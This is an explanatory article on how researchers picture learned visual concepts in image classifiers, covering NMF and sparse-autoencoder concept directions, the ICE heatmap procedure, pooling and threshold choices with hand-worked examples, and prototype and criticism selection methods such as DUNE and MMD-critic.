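# Concept prototypes and thresholded heatmaps: showing what a learned visual concept detects in images

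## Learned visual concepts and the basic procedure for picturing them

Concept prototypes and thresholded heatmaps are pictures that researchers use to show what an image-recognition network has learned to detect. The network turns an image into numbers, layer by layer, and some patterns in those numbers stand for something visual, such as a dog's floppy ear, a bicycle wheel or the colour blue. Such a pattern is a learned concept. Usually nobody has named it in advance, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it responds to.

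To picture a learned concept, researchers run a large set of real images through the network and pick out the *prototype images*, those in which the concept is strongest. They overlay each one with a *heatmap*, which uses colour or brightness to show how strong the concept is in each part of the image. Often they keep only the area where the concept's strength exceeds a cut-off, the *threshold*, and this area is called the *mask*. A person looks at a handful of these pictures and concludes, say, that the concept is "floppy ears". Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, describe this as common practice, but object that the pictures often leave a concept's meaning unclear.

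The word "prototype" also refers to the reference vectors that prototype networks such as ProtoPNet learn during training, each tied to a patch of a training image. These *prototypical parts* are part of the model, whereas a prototype image is an illustration that a researcher picks afterwards.

### Feature maps and concept directions

A colour image 224 pixels on a side is a grid of 224 × 224 positions with three numbers at each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the previous layer's output. Each layer outputs a *feature map*, a coarser grid with many more numbers at each position. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, write its size as h × w × c, where h and w are the height and width of the grid and c is the number of channels, often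 256 or 512 in deep layers.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures a layer's activations as a cube that can be sliced in different directions. A slice at one grid position, through all the channels, gives the activation vector of that cell, a list of c numbers, one per channel. A slice at one channel, across all the positions, gives a small greyscale image of where that channel is active.

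Vision transformers, the other main family of image models, cut the image into square patches and keep one vector per patch through all their layers. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image becomes a 14 × 14 grid. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) treats a transformer's patch vector and a convolutional network's cell vector as the same kind of object, so the definitions here cover both. Transformers often carry an extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches for the final prediction. A heatmap cannot show the class token because it has no position on the grid.

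The *receptive field* of a cell is the set of pixels that can influence its vector. In deep layers it extends well beyond the square of the image that the cell seems to cover. The pixels with appreciable influence form the *effective receptive field*. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence follows a roughly bell-shaped curve around the centre, and that the effective receptive field fills only a fraction of the whole receptive field.

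A cell's vector lies in a c-dimensional space, and a *concept direction* is a vector in the same space that represents one visual concept. The further a cell's vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present at that cell. Concept directions usually come from one of three sources.

The simplest direction is a single channel, represented by a vector with a 1 in that channel and 0 everywhere else. For example, one channel in a network that classifies places responds to table lamps, and one in a network that classifies objects responds to bicycle wheels. Channels tend to match more human concepts than random directions do. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) randomly rotated the 256 channels of one layer, which loses no information, and the number of distinct human-labelled concepts that single channels matched fell by 80%. Many channels still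 respond to several unrelated things. Kim and colleagues, following a widely held view, attribute this to superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so most concepts have to lie along mixtures of channels.

**A factor from non-negative matrix factorisation.** To find such mixtures, researchers stack the activation vectors of many cells from many images as the rows of a table, then look for a few directions that can be combined to approximate every row. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) does this without allowing negative values in the directions or in the amounts of each. This suits networks that use the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero, so its activations are never negative. A single factor is also easier to interpret because the parts can only add up and never cancel.

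The user chooses how many directions, or factors, to extract, and the number changes what the heatmaps show. In Collins and colleagues' tests on a set of gymnastics photographs, one factor covered most of the gymnast's body, and two separated her midsection from her limbs. Three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) compares NMF with k-means clustering, which assigns each activation vector to exactly one concept, and with principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative amounts and forces the directions to be perpendicular. On the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, averaged over ten classes of the ImageNet photo collection, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. The study also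 extracted concepts repeatedly from different subsets of the data and measured how much the results disagreed. The disagreement was 0.08 for k-means, 0.14 for NMF and 0.38 for PCA. NMF is nearly as accurate as PCA and much more consistent across subsets, which is a fair reason for its popularity in this work.

**A sparse-autoencoder feature.** A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, an activation vector x becomes a long list of feature values f(x) and then an approximation x̂ of the original:

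f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

ReLU is the rectified linear unit, W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Training minimises the error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of f(x), and the penalty drives most feature values to zero for any one patch. The dictionary has many more features than the layer has dimensions. One of Stevens and colleagues' autoencoders has 24,576 features, one of which responds to car accidents, plane crashes, cartoon crashes and damaged metal in general. A feature's concept direction is its column in W_dec.

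There is good evidence that such features are easier to interpret than single channels. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared pictures of features and of raw neurons from every layer of a vision transformer, using 640 pictures per layer and raters who did not know which was which. Both the researchers and 16 outside participants found the features more interpretable in every layer, though less so in the middle layers.

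Factors and autoencoder features come from the same kind of calculation. Fel and colleagues' 2023 framework treats k-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders as ways of approximating a table of activations by the product of a table of amounts and a table of directions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also holds that the unsupervised methods differ only in their constraints. The resulting directions have index numbers but no names, and people look at prototype images to find out whether each one has a stable meaning. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), Akash, Bhusal and colleagues followed the leading factor of one NMF-based method through several photographs of electric guitars and found it on a different region each time.

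### The concept map and the concept score

Once a concept has a direction, each cell of the feature map gets one number measuring how strongly the concept is present there. This grid of numbers is the *concept map*. For a channel, it is that channel's slice of the cube. For an autoencoder feature, it is the feature's value at each patch, and for an NMF factor, it is the amount of the factor used to rebuild each cell.

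That amount differs from the overlap (dot product) between the cell's vector and the concept's direction. Suppose a layer has two channels, one concept has direction (1, 0), another has direction (1, 1), and a cell's vector is (3, 2). The dot product is 3 with the first direction and 5 with the second. But the only exact way to build (3, 2) from the two directions is one part of (1, 0) and two parts of (1, 1), so the first concept's map gets a 1 at this cell, not a 3. The map of an NMF concept therefore depends on which other concepts the factorisation found.

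Ranking images requires one number per image, but a concept map has h × w numbers. *Pooling* reduces the map to a single *concept score* by taking its mean or maximum. The mean favors images where the concept covers a large area, while a single strong cell anywhere in the map is enough to give a high maximum.

### Three questions that one picture seems to answer

A concept heatmap over a photograph shows only where the concept fires. People tend to read it as also showing which pixels made the concept fire and whether the concept affected the model's prediction. But a concept can fire in one place because of pixels elsewhere, and it can fire without affecting the prediction.

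A heatmap can highlight the wrong pixels because a cell's vector depends on more of the image than the cell covers. In a vision transformer, self-attention lets every patch draw on every other patch, layer after layer. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained autoencoders on the layers of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and found a feature they labelled "Despair". In their example image, the feature was strongest on a patch of background floor. Tracing the activation back through the network to the input, an operation called *attribution*, showed that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature fired only when the pills occurred together with a frowning face. A heatmap of this feature highlights the floor, so a viewer who trusts it will wrongly associate the feature with floors.

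Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and flagged those whose strongest patches did not match the traced evidence. Before layer 9 such features were scarce, and all of them belonged to the class token. Their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The judgement is subjective, as Han and colleagues admit, and it comes from one model. Taken at face value, it means that even in the worst layer, about six in seven features fire roughly where the evidence for them lies. Assuming this match is therefore usually reasonable, but it is unsafe for any single feature.

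Knowing which pixels a concept responds to doesn't tell us which property of those pixels matters. Gu and colleagues show two autoencoder features that activate on nearly the same regions of the same images, though one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. Colour and texture can also occupy the same pixels, as on a red, striped wing.

Looking at the input cannot show whether the concept affected the prediction, because that depends on the layers between the feature map and the output. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes this objection to Network Dissection, arguing that a match between the region where a channel is active and the region where people see a concept does not show whether removing the channel would change what the network does with that concept. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes a similar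 distinction for factorisation. Factorising a network's activations describes what it detected, factorising the gradients describes what would change its behaviour, and factorising the attributions describes what caused its present behaviour. The resulting groups may differ.

Researchers therefore test the effect on the prediction by intervening. Stevens and colleagues encode a patch's activation vector x with the autoencoder, change the value of one feature, decode the result, and add back the reconstruction error, so that everything the autoencoder failed to capture stays as it was. If the change sets feature k to zero, the terms that did not change cancel and what is left is

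x′ = x − f_k(x) · d_k

where d_k is the direction of feature k. The altered vectors go on through the rest of the model. If the prediction moves, the feature mattered for this image. If it stays put, the feature may have fired brightly and in the right place without doing anything.

Prototype images and heatmaps show what a concept detects, but not whether the classifier needs it. Akash and colleagues measured how far a classifier's performance recovers as its highest-ranked concepts are put back and how far it degrades as they are removed. Each score has a maximum of 1. For a ResNet34 on 500 ImageNet classes, the ICE method scored 0.907 for putting concepts back and 0.545 for removing them. FACE, a later NMF method that also fits its concepts to the classifier's output, scored 0.952 and 0.939. So the concepts that ICE ranks highest are nearly sufficient for the classifier's decision, but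 it can often reach the same decision without them, presumably because other parts of the activations carry the same evidence.

Pictures of a concept and its effect on the prediction can together explain something that neither would explain alone. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) examines a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 classified as a shovel. An ordinary attribution map showed which area mattered but not why. The CRAFT method, which scores each concept's importance separately from drawing it, traced the error to two concepts, dirt and the kind of ski trousers people wear to clear snow from a driveway.

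### The ICE procedure

*Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020; published 2021) describes Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE) and reports an experiment with human participants. ICE is still a standard baseline in 2026, and its procedure for picturing concepts is short enough to follow by hand.

1. Run a set of images of one class through the network and take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Stack the activation vectors of all cells of all images as the rows of a matrix V. With N images, V has N·h·w rows and c columns. Factorise it as V = SP + U. The rows of P are the concept directions, S holds the amount of each concept at each cell, and U is the remainder. S and P contain no negative numbers, and the algorithm chooses them to make U small.

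2. Take one concept, that is, one column of S. Cut it into N pieces and fold each piece back into an h × w grid. These grids are the concept maps. Average each one over its cells to get the concept score of that image.

3. Sort the images by this score and keep the highest few as prototype images.

4. Rescale the concept map of each prototype image to run from 0 to 1. From every cell, subtract the smallest value in the map, then divide by the difference between the largest and the smallest.

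5. Keep only the cells whose rescaled value is above 0.5, and highlight the matching part of the image.

The paper specifies a "min-max normalization" before the cut at 0.5 but leaves open whether the minimum and maximum come from each map separately or from all maps together. Step 4 normalizes each map separately, which gives every picture the full range from dark to bright. Akash and colleagues also rescale their concept maps to that range. The paper also does not specify how to convert the mask from the coarse grid back to pixels.

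The stacking in step 1 discards information about where each vector came from. Collins and colleagues, who factorised activations in the same way two years earlier, note that shuffling the rows does not change the result. The factorisation therefore cannot separate patches based on position alone. Fel and colleagues complain in CRAFT that a method working on individual cells will treat grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as distinct concepts, but this can happen only if the network has already given the two patches different vectors, for example because their surroundings differ.

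The average in step 2 has a justification that the maximum lacks. Many convolutional classifiers end by averaging the feature map over its cells and multiplying the result by a weight vector w for each class. Averaging is a linear operation, so it passes through the factorisation. Write s̄_k for the mean of concept k's map, p_k for its direction, ū for the average remainder and b for a constant. The output for the class is then

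output = s̄_1 (w·p_1) + s̄_2 (w·p_2) + … + w·ū + b

For a network of this shape and a factorisation at its last layer, each concept contributes its score times a fixed number, w·p_k, to the prediction. The picture does not show w·p_k. If w·p_k is zero, the concept has no effect on the prediction for this class, however bright the heatmap.

### Three maps worked by hand

Suppose a network turns 224-pixel images into a 4 × 4 grid, and that three images have the following invented concept maps for the same concept. Map A is zero except in the middle:

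| Map A | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Map B has twelve cells at 2 and four cells at 1. Map C has fifteen cells at 0.1 and one cell at 0.2. The positions of the cells don't affect the arithmetic.

The first step is to compute the concept scores, each of which is the mean of 16 cells. The cells of A add up to 8 + 5 + 5 + 2 = 20, so its score is 20 / 16 = 1.25. The cells of B add up to 12 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 28, so its score is 1.75. The cells of C add up to 15 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.7, so its score is about 0.11. B ranks first, A second and C third.

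The next step rescales A, B and C to run from 0 to 1. The smallest value in A is 0 and the largest is 8, so dividing by 8 turns the four active cells into 1, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.25. Three of them exceed 0.5. In B the smallest value is 1 and the range is also 1, so the cells at 1 become 0 and the twelve cells at 2 become 1, which exceeds 0.5. In C the fifteen cells at 0.1 become 0 and the single cell at 0.2 becomes 1, so the mask is that one cell.

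Each cell covers a square 224 / 4 = 56 pixels on a side, or 3,136 pixels. If we simply fill in the squares, A's mask is an L-shaped region of 9,408 pixels in the middle of the image.

| Map | Smallest value | Largest value | Concept score (mean) | Cells in the mask | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 1.25 | 3 of 16 | 18.75% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | about 0.11 | 1 of 16 | 6.25% |

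Prototype B ranks first, and in it the concept is weak and present nearly everywhere. Its strongest cell is a quarter as strong as A's. A viewer who sees B first sees three quarters of the image lit up and will probably take the concept for a background or a texture, while A suggests an object or part of one.

C is the more worrying case. Its peak is one fortieth of A's and its values hardly vary over the image, yet its heatmap shows one crisp, fully bright square that looks like as strong a detection as anything in A, because the rescaling has stretched a difference of 0.1 over the entire colour range. The picture gives no sign of this, but printing the largest raw value next to each heatmap would make it obvious. A completely flat map is worse still. Its largest and smallest values are equal, so the formula divides by zero, and the recipe does not describe what the software should do then.

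The same raw value can also be above the threshold in one image and below it in another. A cell at 2 is left out of A's mask because its neighbours are stronger, but it is included in B's because no cell in B is stronger. The four cells at 1 in B look as if the concept were absent there, even though their value is five times that of the one cell highlighted in C.

The heatmaps do not depend on the concept's effect on the class output. If w·p_k is 0.4 for this concept, then by the last-layer formula A adds 0.5 to the output for the class, B adds 0.7 and C adds about 0.04. If w·p_k is 0, all three add nothing, but their heatmaps are the same.

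### What the procedure settles without discussion

People who use this procedure usually report which layer and how many concepts they chose, but they tend not to mention four other choices.

The first is the *image pool*, the set of images from which the prototypes come. C ranked last here, but in a pool of images like C it would be a prototype, and its single bright square would be shown as an example of the concept. ICE draws its pool from one class. CRAFT's pool contains the images that the network assigns to the class, including mistakes, on the grounds that the aim is to understand the model rather than the people who labelled the photographs.

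The *pooling rule* determines how the images rank. Under the maximum, A ranks first with 8, B is second with 2, and C stays last with 0.2. If only the top image is shown, it will be A under the maximum and B under the other rule, and these two images suggest different concepts.

The concept map also has to be converted back to pixels. The crudest option is to paint 56-pixel squares. Collins and colleagues enlarge the map smoothly by interpolation, which rounds off the corners and shifts the edge of the mask. CRAFT instead traces the concept's value back through the network to the input, which can highlight pixels that no enlargement of the concept map would reach.

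The last choice is the *threshold*. A threshold at half of each map's own range always highlights at least one cell, because the largest cell rescales to 1. Collins and colleagues instead use the 75th percentile of the values across the whole set of images. For these three maps, that threshold is 2, which leaves four highlighted cells in A, twelve in B, and none in C.

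## Choosing the prototype images

If the collection of images or the scoring rule changes, other images become the prototypes, even though the network and the concept stay the same.

### The image pool

ICE searches the images of one class, but researchers who study a whole layer usually search an entire dataset, often ImageNet. Searching one class ties the images to one prediction, but it cannot show whether the concept is specific to that class. Suppose a concept found in images of electric guitars also fires on violins and polished tables. A viewer who sees only guitars will call it "guitar body", when "varnished wood" would be more accurate.

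Widening the pool can make prototypes less reliable for NMF concepts, because the factorisation minimises the remainder only for the images that went into it. On other classes the remainder can be large, and then a high amount of the factor is weak evidence that the concept is present. Sparse-autoencoder features avoid this problem if their training images covered all the classes.

A one-class pool also requires deciding which images belong to the class. CRAFT uses the network's predictions, and Fel and colleagues warn that using only correctly classified images can hide biases and failures. For example, a ResNet50 classified an image of an astronaut as a shovel. A shovel pool built from human labels would leave out that image and the mistake it reveals.

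A pool built from predictions also omits the photographs of shovels that the network misclassified. It is the right pool for studying what makes the network predict "shovel", but studying why the network misses some shovels requires the labelled images as well. A researcher can combine the two sets and mark each image as correct, wrongly included or wrongly left out.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that scanning all of ImageNet for a feature's strongest images took 4,252 seconds (about 71 minutes) on one GPU. Their own method, which generates an image instead of retrieving one, took 96 seconds. This comparison makes retrieval look slower than it is when many features are studied, because one scan computes the whole layer's activations and can record the top images for thousands of features at once.

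### From a concept map to a concept score

Of the three maps worked by hand earlier, the mean ranks map B first and the maximum ranks map A first. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) compare these two rules with two others in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. Concept whitening is a module that replaces a normalisation step in a convolutional network and rotates the layer's activation space so that each chosen concept lies along its own axis. Activations along an axis can be negative, so the third rule averages only the positive cells. The fourth averages the maxima of small blocks of cells.

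Applied to the three maps, with blocks of 2 × 2 cells and the weak cells of B scattered over several blocks, the rules give these scores:

| Pooling rule | Map A | Map B | Map C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all cells | 1.25 | 1.75 | about 0.11 | B |
| Maximum | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | A |
| Mean of positive cells | 5 | 1.75 | about 0.11 | A |
| Mean of block maxima | 5 | 2 | 0.125 | A |

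Only the plain mean ranks B, where the concept is weak but widespread, above A, where it is strong but compact. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of concept. Colours and textures spread over much of the concept map, so an average over all cells captures them. An object usually sits in one place, so its few strong cells are lost in that average, but the maximum keeps them.

To test this, Chen and colleagues put the module into the 2nd or the 16th layer of a ResNet18 that classifies scenes, and trained it on three concepts. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

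| Pooling rule | Airplane, layer 2 | Bed, layer 2 | Person, layer 2 | Airplane, layer 16 | Bed, layer 16 | Person, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all cells | 0.820 | 0.687 | 0.714 | 0.981 | 0.853 | 0.918 |
| Maximum | 0.716 | 0.589 | 0.759 | 0.992 | 0.904 | 0.969 |
| Mean of positive cells | 0.798 | 0.614 | 0.757 | 0.992 | 0.924 | 0.968 |
| Mean of block maxima | 0.818 | 0.692 | 0.757 | 0.993 | 0.906 | 0.966 |

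In layer 16, where the network represents objects, the mean is the worst rule for all three concepts. In layer 2, the maximum is the worst for airplanes and beds but the best for people, which the explanation does not predict. The block rule is the best or close to it in every case. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the maps. Deep layers have small maps with few blocks to average, so the rule acts mostly like the maximum, while in the large maps of early layers it acts mostly like the mean. A vision transformer keeps the same grid in all its layers, so the block rule would not adapt in this way.

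These numbers come from one network and three concepts. The pooling rule was also used to train the module, so changing it changed both the concept's direction and the ranking of the images. When the concept direction is already fixed, as with an NMF factor, the rule affects only the ranking, and that effect could be smaller or larger.

The choice also affects what a person would call the concept. With the module in layer 2, the top ten images for "bed" shared warm colours when ranked by the mean, and boundaries between colours when ranked by the maximum. The top ten for "person" showed dense texture when ranked by the mean, and a dark background with vertical lights when ranked by the block rule.

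Zhou and colleagues combine the two simple rules, adding 0.3 times the maximum to 0.7 times the mean after setting negative cells to zero. This gives A about 3.3 and B about 1.8. They found the mixture more stable than the pure maximum, though they used it to steer an image generator, not to rank photographs.

For last-layer concepts like ICE's, the mean is useful because it is proportional to the concept's contribution to the output. The maximum is better for showing the concept at its clearest. If a figure reports which rule was used, readers can tell whether the images show the concept's largest contributions or its clearest examples.

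### Whole images, crops or single patches

A whole photograph often contains too much to make clear what a feature detects. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used human annotation to interpret about 6,600 autoencoder features across all the layers of three vision transformers. It found the top whole images uninformative for early-layer features, which often fire on only a few patches, sometimes just one. For example, one first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside one patch. Someone looking at the whole photograph is unlikely to guess that a corner in a single patch made it a top image.

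The study therefore showed the strongest patches next to the images. It also listed the class labels of the top images and the classes that score highest when the classifier is applied directly to the feature's direction. The labels helped most with late layers, where features represent objects and their parts.

Single patches fail in other cases. The "Despair" feature in CLIP fired on a piece of bare floor, and a row of floor patches would mislead a viewer more than the whole scene would. Other transformer features respond to a position in the image, regardless of its content. Their top patches have no visual content in common, and the pattern appears only when the researcher marks the patches on the full images or averages the concept map over many images. Showing the whole image with the strongest patch outlined, and that patch enlarged beside it, handles all these cases but takes more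 space.

Crops are an intermediate option. CRAFT cuts its images into crops, enlarges each to the network's input size, runs each one through the network and displays those that score highest on a concept. An earlier method, ACE, cut out irregular segments and filled the surroundings with a constant value, which can introduce artefacts. Fel and colleagues argue that rectangular crops are safer because modern networks are trained on many crops. But an enlarged crop lacks its original surroundings and has a different scale, so its score can differ from the response that the same area produced in the original image.

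To find out how much of an image to keep, Chen and colleagues slid a 32-pixel square over each top image in 5-pixel steps and recorded where it lowered the activation most. In layer 12 the "horse" axis depended on parts that resembled horse legs, and in layer 16 on the horse's body. A fixed crop size would be too large for layer 12 and too small for layer 16.

Another option is to skip pooling and rank the cells themselves. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this, calling each cell or patch vector an activation instance. One image can then appear several times in the ranking. Among maps A, B and C, the three strongest cells all belong to A, so a figure with three prototypes would show the same photograph three times. *DUNE* allows this because different regions of an image may show different concepts. For a figure meant to show variety, it is more sensible to keep only the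 strongest cell from each image, which ranks the images in the same order as max pooling.

### How many to show

Published figures show few images. Zhou and colleagues show the top four, Chen and colleagues the top ten, and Bağcı and colleagues the top sixteen for a unit they suspect has several meanings.

Showing more prototype images makes it less likely that they miss something a unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to two unrelated things, the second accounts for one in five of its strong activations, and the two are randomly mixed in the ranking. The chance that the top four images contain no example of the second is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For the top sixteen it is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. If the second thing accounts for one in ten, the chances are about 66% and 19%.

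Random mixing is an optimistic assumption. If the second thing always activates the unit slightly less than the first, all sixteen top images can show the first, and adding more helps only slowly.

### Sorting the top examples by cause

When the prototype images are mixed, the viewer has to decide which ones belong together. DUNE groups them by what caused the activation in the previous layer, on the premise that a unit which responds to two concepts receives its input from different units for each.

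The method starts from the top activation instances of one unit. In a linear step, the unit's value before the activation function is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, so each previous unit contributes its value times its weight. For example, a unit might have weights (1, 1, 2) and a constant of zero. If a patch showing a dog produces (6, 0, 0) in the previous layer and a patch showing a violin produces (0, 0, 3), both give the unit a value of 6, so its activation does not distinguish them. But the contributions are (6, 0, 0) for the dog and (0, 0, 6) for the violin, which point in different directions.

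Bağcı and colleagues scale every contribution vector to length 1, so that the vectors differ only in pattern, not strength. They group the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters, determines their number from the data and leaves ambiguous points unassigned. The more familiar k-means algorithm needs the number of clusters in advance, which a person inspecting an unknown unit doesn't know. DUNE then splits the unit into one subunit per cluster and divides the weights among them so that the subunits add up exactly to the original unit.

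In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, this divided one unit into two subunits and another into four, each with more uniform top images. Over the whole layer, a score for the similarity of a unit's top examples rose from 36.2 to 64.9, and the accuracy of a classifier built on the layer stayed the same.

That score relies on the model's own representations, which favours a method that groups examples by the model's own activity. A ranking by three vision-language models is a more independent check. They placed DUNE second of twelve methods, behind a method related to NMF, and the original units ninth. Another measure scores how well a single-concept description of each unit predicts its activation over the whole dataset, including weak activations. This score rose from 10.5 to 34.1.

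The clustering can split one concept into two if the concept reaches a unit by different routes, as a dog's face might when seen from the front and from the side. It can also group two concepts together if they share a route. A person still has to check the clusters, but now compares a few small groups of images instead of one mixed row.

When a concept looks muddled, CRAFT instead takes the 10% of crops that score highest on it and factorises their activations again in an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged things that belong to the same class. This gives a set of sub-concepts, each with its own top crops. Both methods start from the strongest examples, so they miss any meaning that appears only in moderately strong ones.

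### Meaning that changes with strength

Zhou and colleagues describe a feature whose most strongly activating images all contain a prominent tennis ball. Images that activate it less strongly show green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often without a ball. Someone who sees only the top four images would call the feature "tennis ball", although it also responds to the court.

The example is suggestive but limited, because it concerns one feature and the weaker images are not photographs. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, produced them with guidance from the feature's activation. Such images also depend on the diffusion model's own training. Zhou and colleagues found that the quality of their images fell when they instead used a model trained only on faces. Real photographs of empty courts that activate the feature moderately would be stronger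 evidence.

An experiment with controlled data gives stronger evidence for this. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. They designed about 60% of the training images so that shape matched position, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The network partly learned to use position as a shortcut for identifying the shape.

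The six images that scored highest for "square" were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. O'Mahony and colleagues then drew six random images from the region where the score for "square" changes sign. Three showed other shapes on the left side of the image, one showed a square on the left, and the other two showed squares elsewhere. The other shapes got part of their score for "square" from being on the left.

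Six images are few, and this was an output unit, whose score can be negative. The score of an NMF factor or autoencoder feature does not cross zero, so the nearest equivalent is the set of images where it is only just active. O'Mahony and colleagues also retrained classifiers on images from the middle of the range, which reduced the classifiers' reliance on misleading cues in two benchmark datasets, one of faces and one of birds. Images from the middle of the range are therefore useful, though mislabelled and odd images collect there too and make the pictures harder to interpret. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) also found that the kinds of human label that fit a unit differ between strong and weak activations.

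### Sampling from the whole range

It helps to show images from several levels of activation. A workable method is to divide the range between zero and the highest score into bands, draw a few images at random from each band, and print their raw scores. The number of images in each band should also be printed, because most of the active images usually fall in the lowest bands. Drawing at random from the whole pool does not give this spread for autoencoder features, because most images score zero on any one feature.

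Zhou and colleagues analyse a smoother alternative, in which the chance of picking image i is proportional to exp(β · s_i), where s_i is the image's concept score and the researcher sets β. With β = 0, all images are equally likely. With β = 1 and the mean scores of maps A, B and C, B gets about 56% of the draws, A 34% and C 11%. With β = 10, B gets more than 99%, so the scheme almost always picks the top image. Zhou and colleagues see this concentration on a few extreme prototypes as a general weakness of retrieval from a finite pool.

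Strong activations are rare, so most images above a high fixed cut-off lie just above it, and a small change in the cut-off adds or removes many images.

For some units, the images that produce the weakest responses also matter. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the monkey visual system, used a computer model of each neuron to find which of 1.2 million ImageNet images excite it most and which suppress it most. It gave all images the same overall contrast within the neuron's receptive field, so that none could rank highly just for being vivid. For neurons that respond in a graded way to most images, the study argues that the top images show only half of the axis along which the neuron's response varies.

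In an artificial network, whether the lowest-scoring images are informative depends on the kind of concept. An NMF factor or an autoencoder feature cannot go below zero, so its lowest-scoring images are the many in which it is absent. DUNE's subunits and the axes of concept whitening can be negative, so their lowest-scoring images are as informative as their highest.

### Criticisms

A viewer can also learn from images that the prototypes do not represent. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, call these images *criticisms* and introduce MMD-critic, an algorithm that selects both prototypes and criticisms. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on this paper, describes prototypes as the majorities in a dataset and criticisms as the minorities.

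The algorithm needs a kernel k(x, y), a function that is large when two images are similar and small when they differ. It measures how well m prototypes z represent n images x by the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(z_i, z_j) − (2/mn) Σ k(z_i, x_j) + (1/n²) Σ k(x_i, x_j)

The first term is the average similarity among the prototypes, so it penalises prototypes that resemble each other. The second rewards prototypes that resemble the data. The third does not depend on which prototypes are chosen. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes the search algorithm, which starts with an empty list, then repeatedly tries every image and adds the one that lowers MMD² most.

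Suppose a pool contains seven pictures of aeroplanes against the sky, two on a white background and one of an unusual shape. The kernel is 1 for two pictures of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The third term of MMD² is then (49 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.54. With a sky picture as the only prototype, MMD² is 1 − 1.4 + 0.54 = 0.14. It is 1.14 with a white-background picture and 1.34 with the unusually shaped aeroplane, so the first prototype is a sky picture. After four steps, the prototypes are three sky pictures and one white-background picture, and MMD² has fallen to 0.015.

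To find criticisms, the algorithm computes the *witness function* for each image, which is its average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

w(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, x_i) − (1/m) Σ k(x, z_j)

For a sky picture this is 0.7 − 0.75 = −0.05, and for a white-background picture it is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. For the odd shape it is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, the largest in absolute value, so it becomes the first criticism. When the algorithm picks several criticisms, it adds a diversity term, the logarithm of the determinant of the table of similarities among them. Two nearly identical criticisms bring the determinant close to zero and make its logarithm very negative, so the algorithm avoids picking both.

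*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applies MMD-critic to CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. Many of the criticisms for aeroplanes have white backgrounds or unusual shapes, which suggests that most aeroplanes in the collection are passenger planes in the sky. This finding describes the photographs and does not show what any network detects.

A researcher can run MMD-critic on the images that activate a concept, using a kernel that compares their activation vectors. The criticisms are then images that activate the concept without resembling its prototypes. *TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) already uses MMD-critic to pick prototypes for concepts in a convolutional network.

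Near misses, which are images that look like the prototypes but score low, are another useful kind of counterexample. If the prototypes are all red, striped wings, a plain red wing with a low score shows that the stripes matter. The algorithm does not search for near misses, but a researcher can find them by listing the images most similar to the prototypes in an earlier layer or another network and sorting them by concept score.

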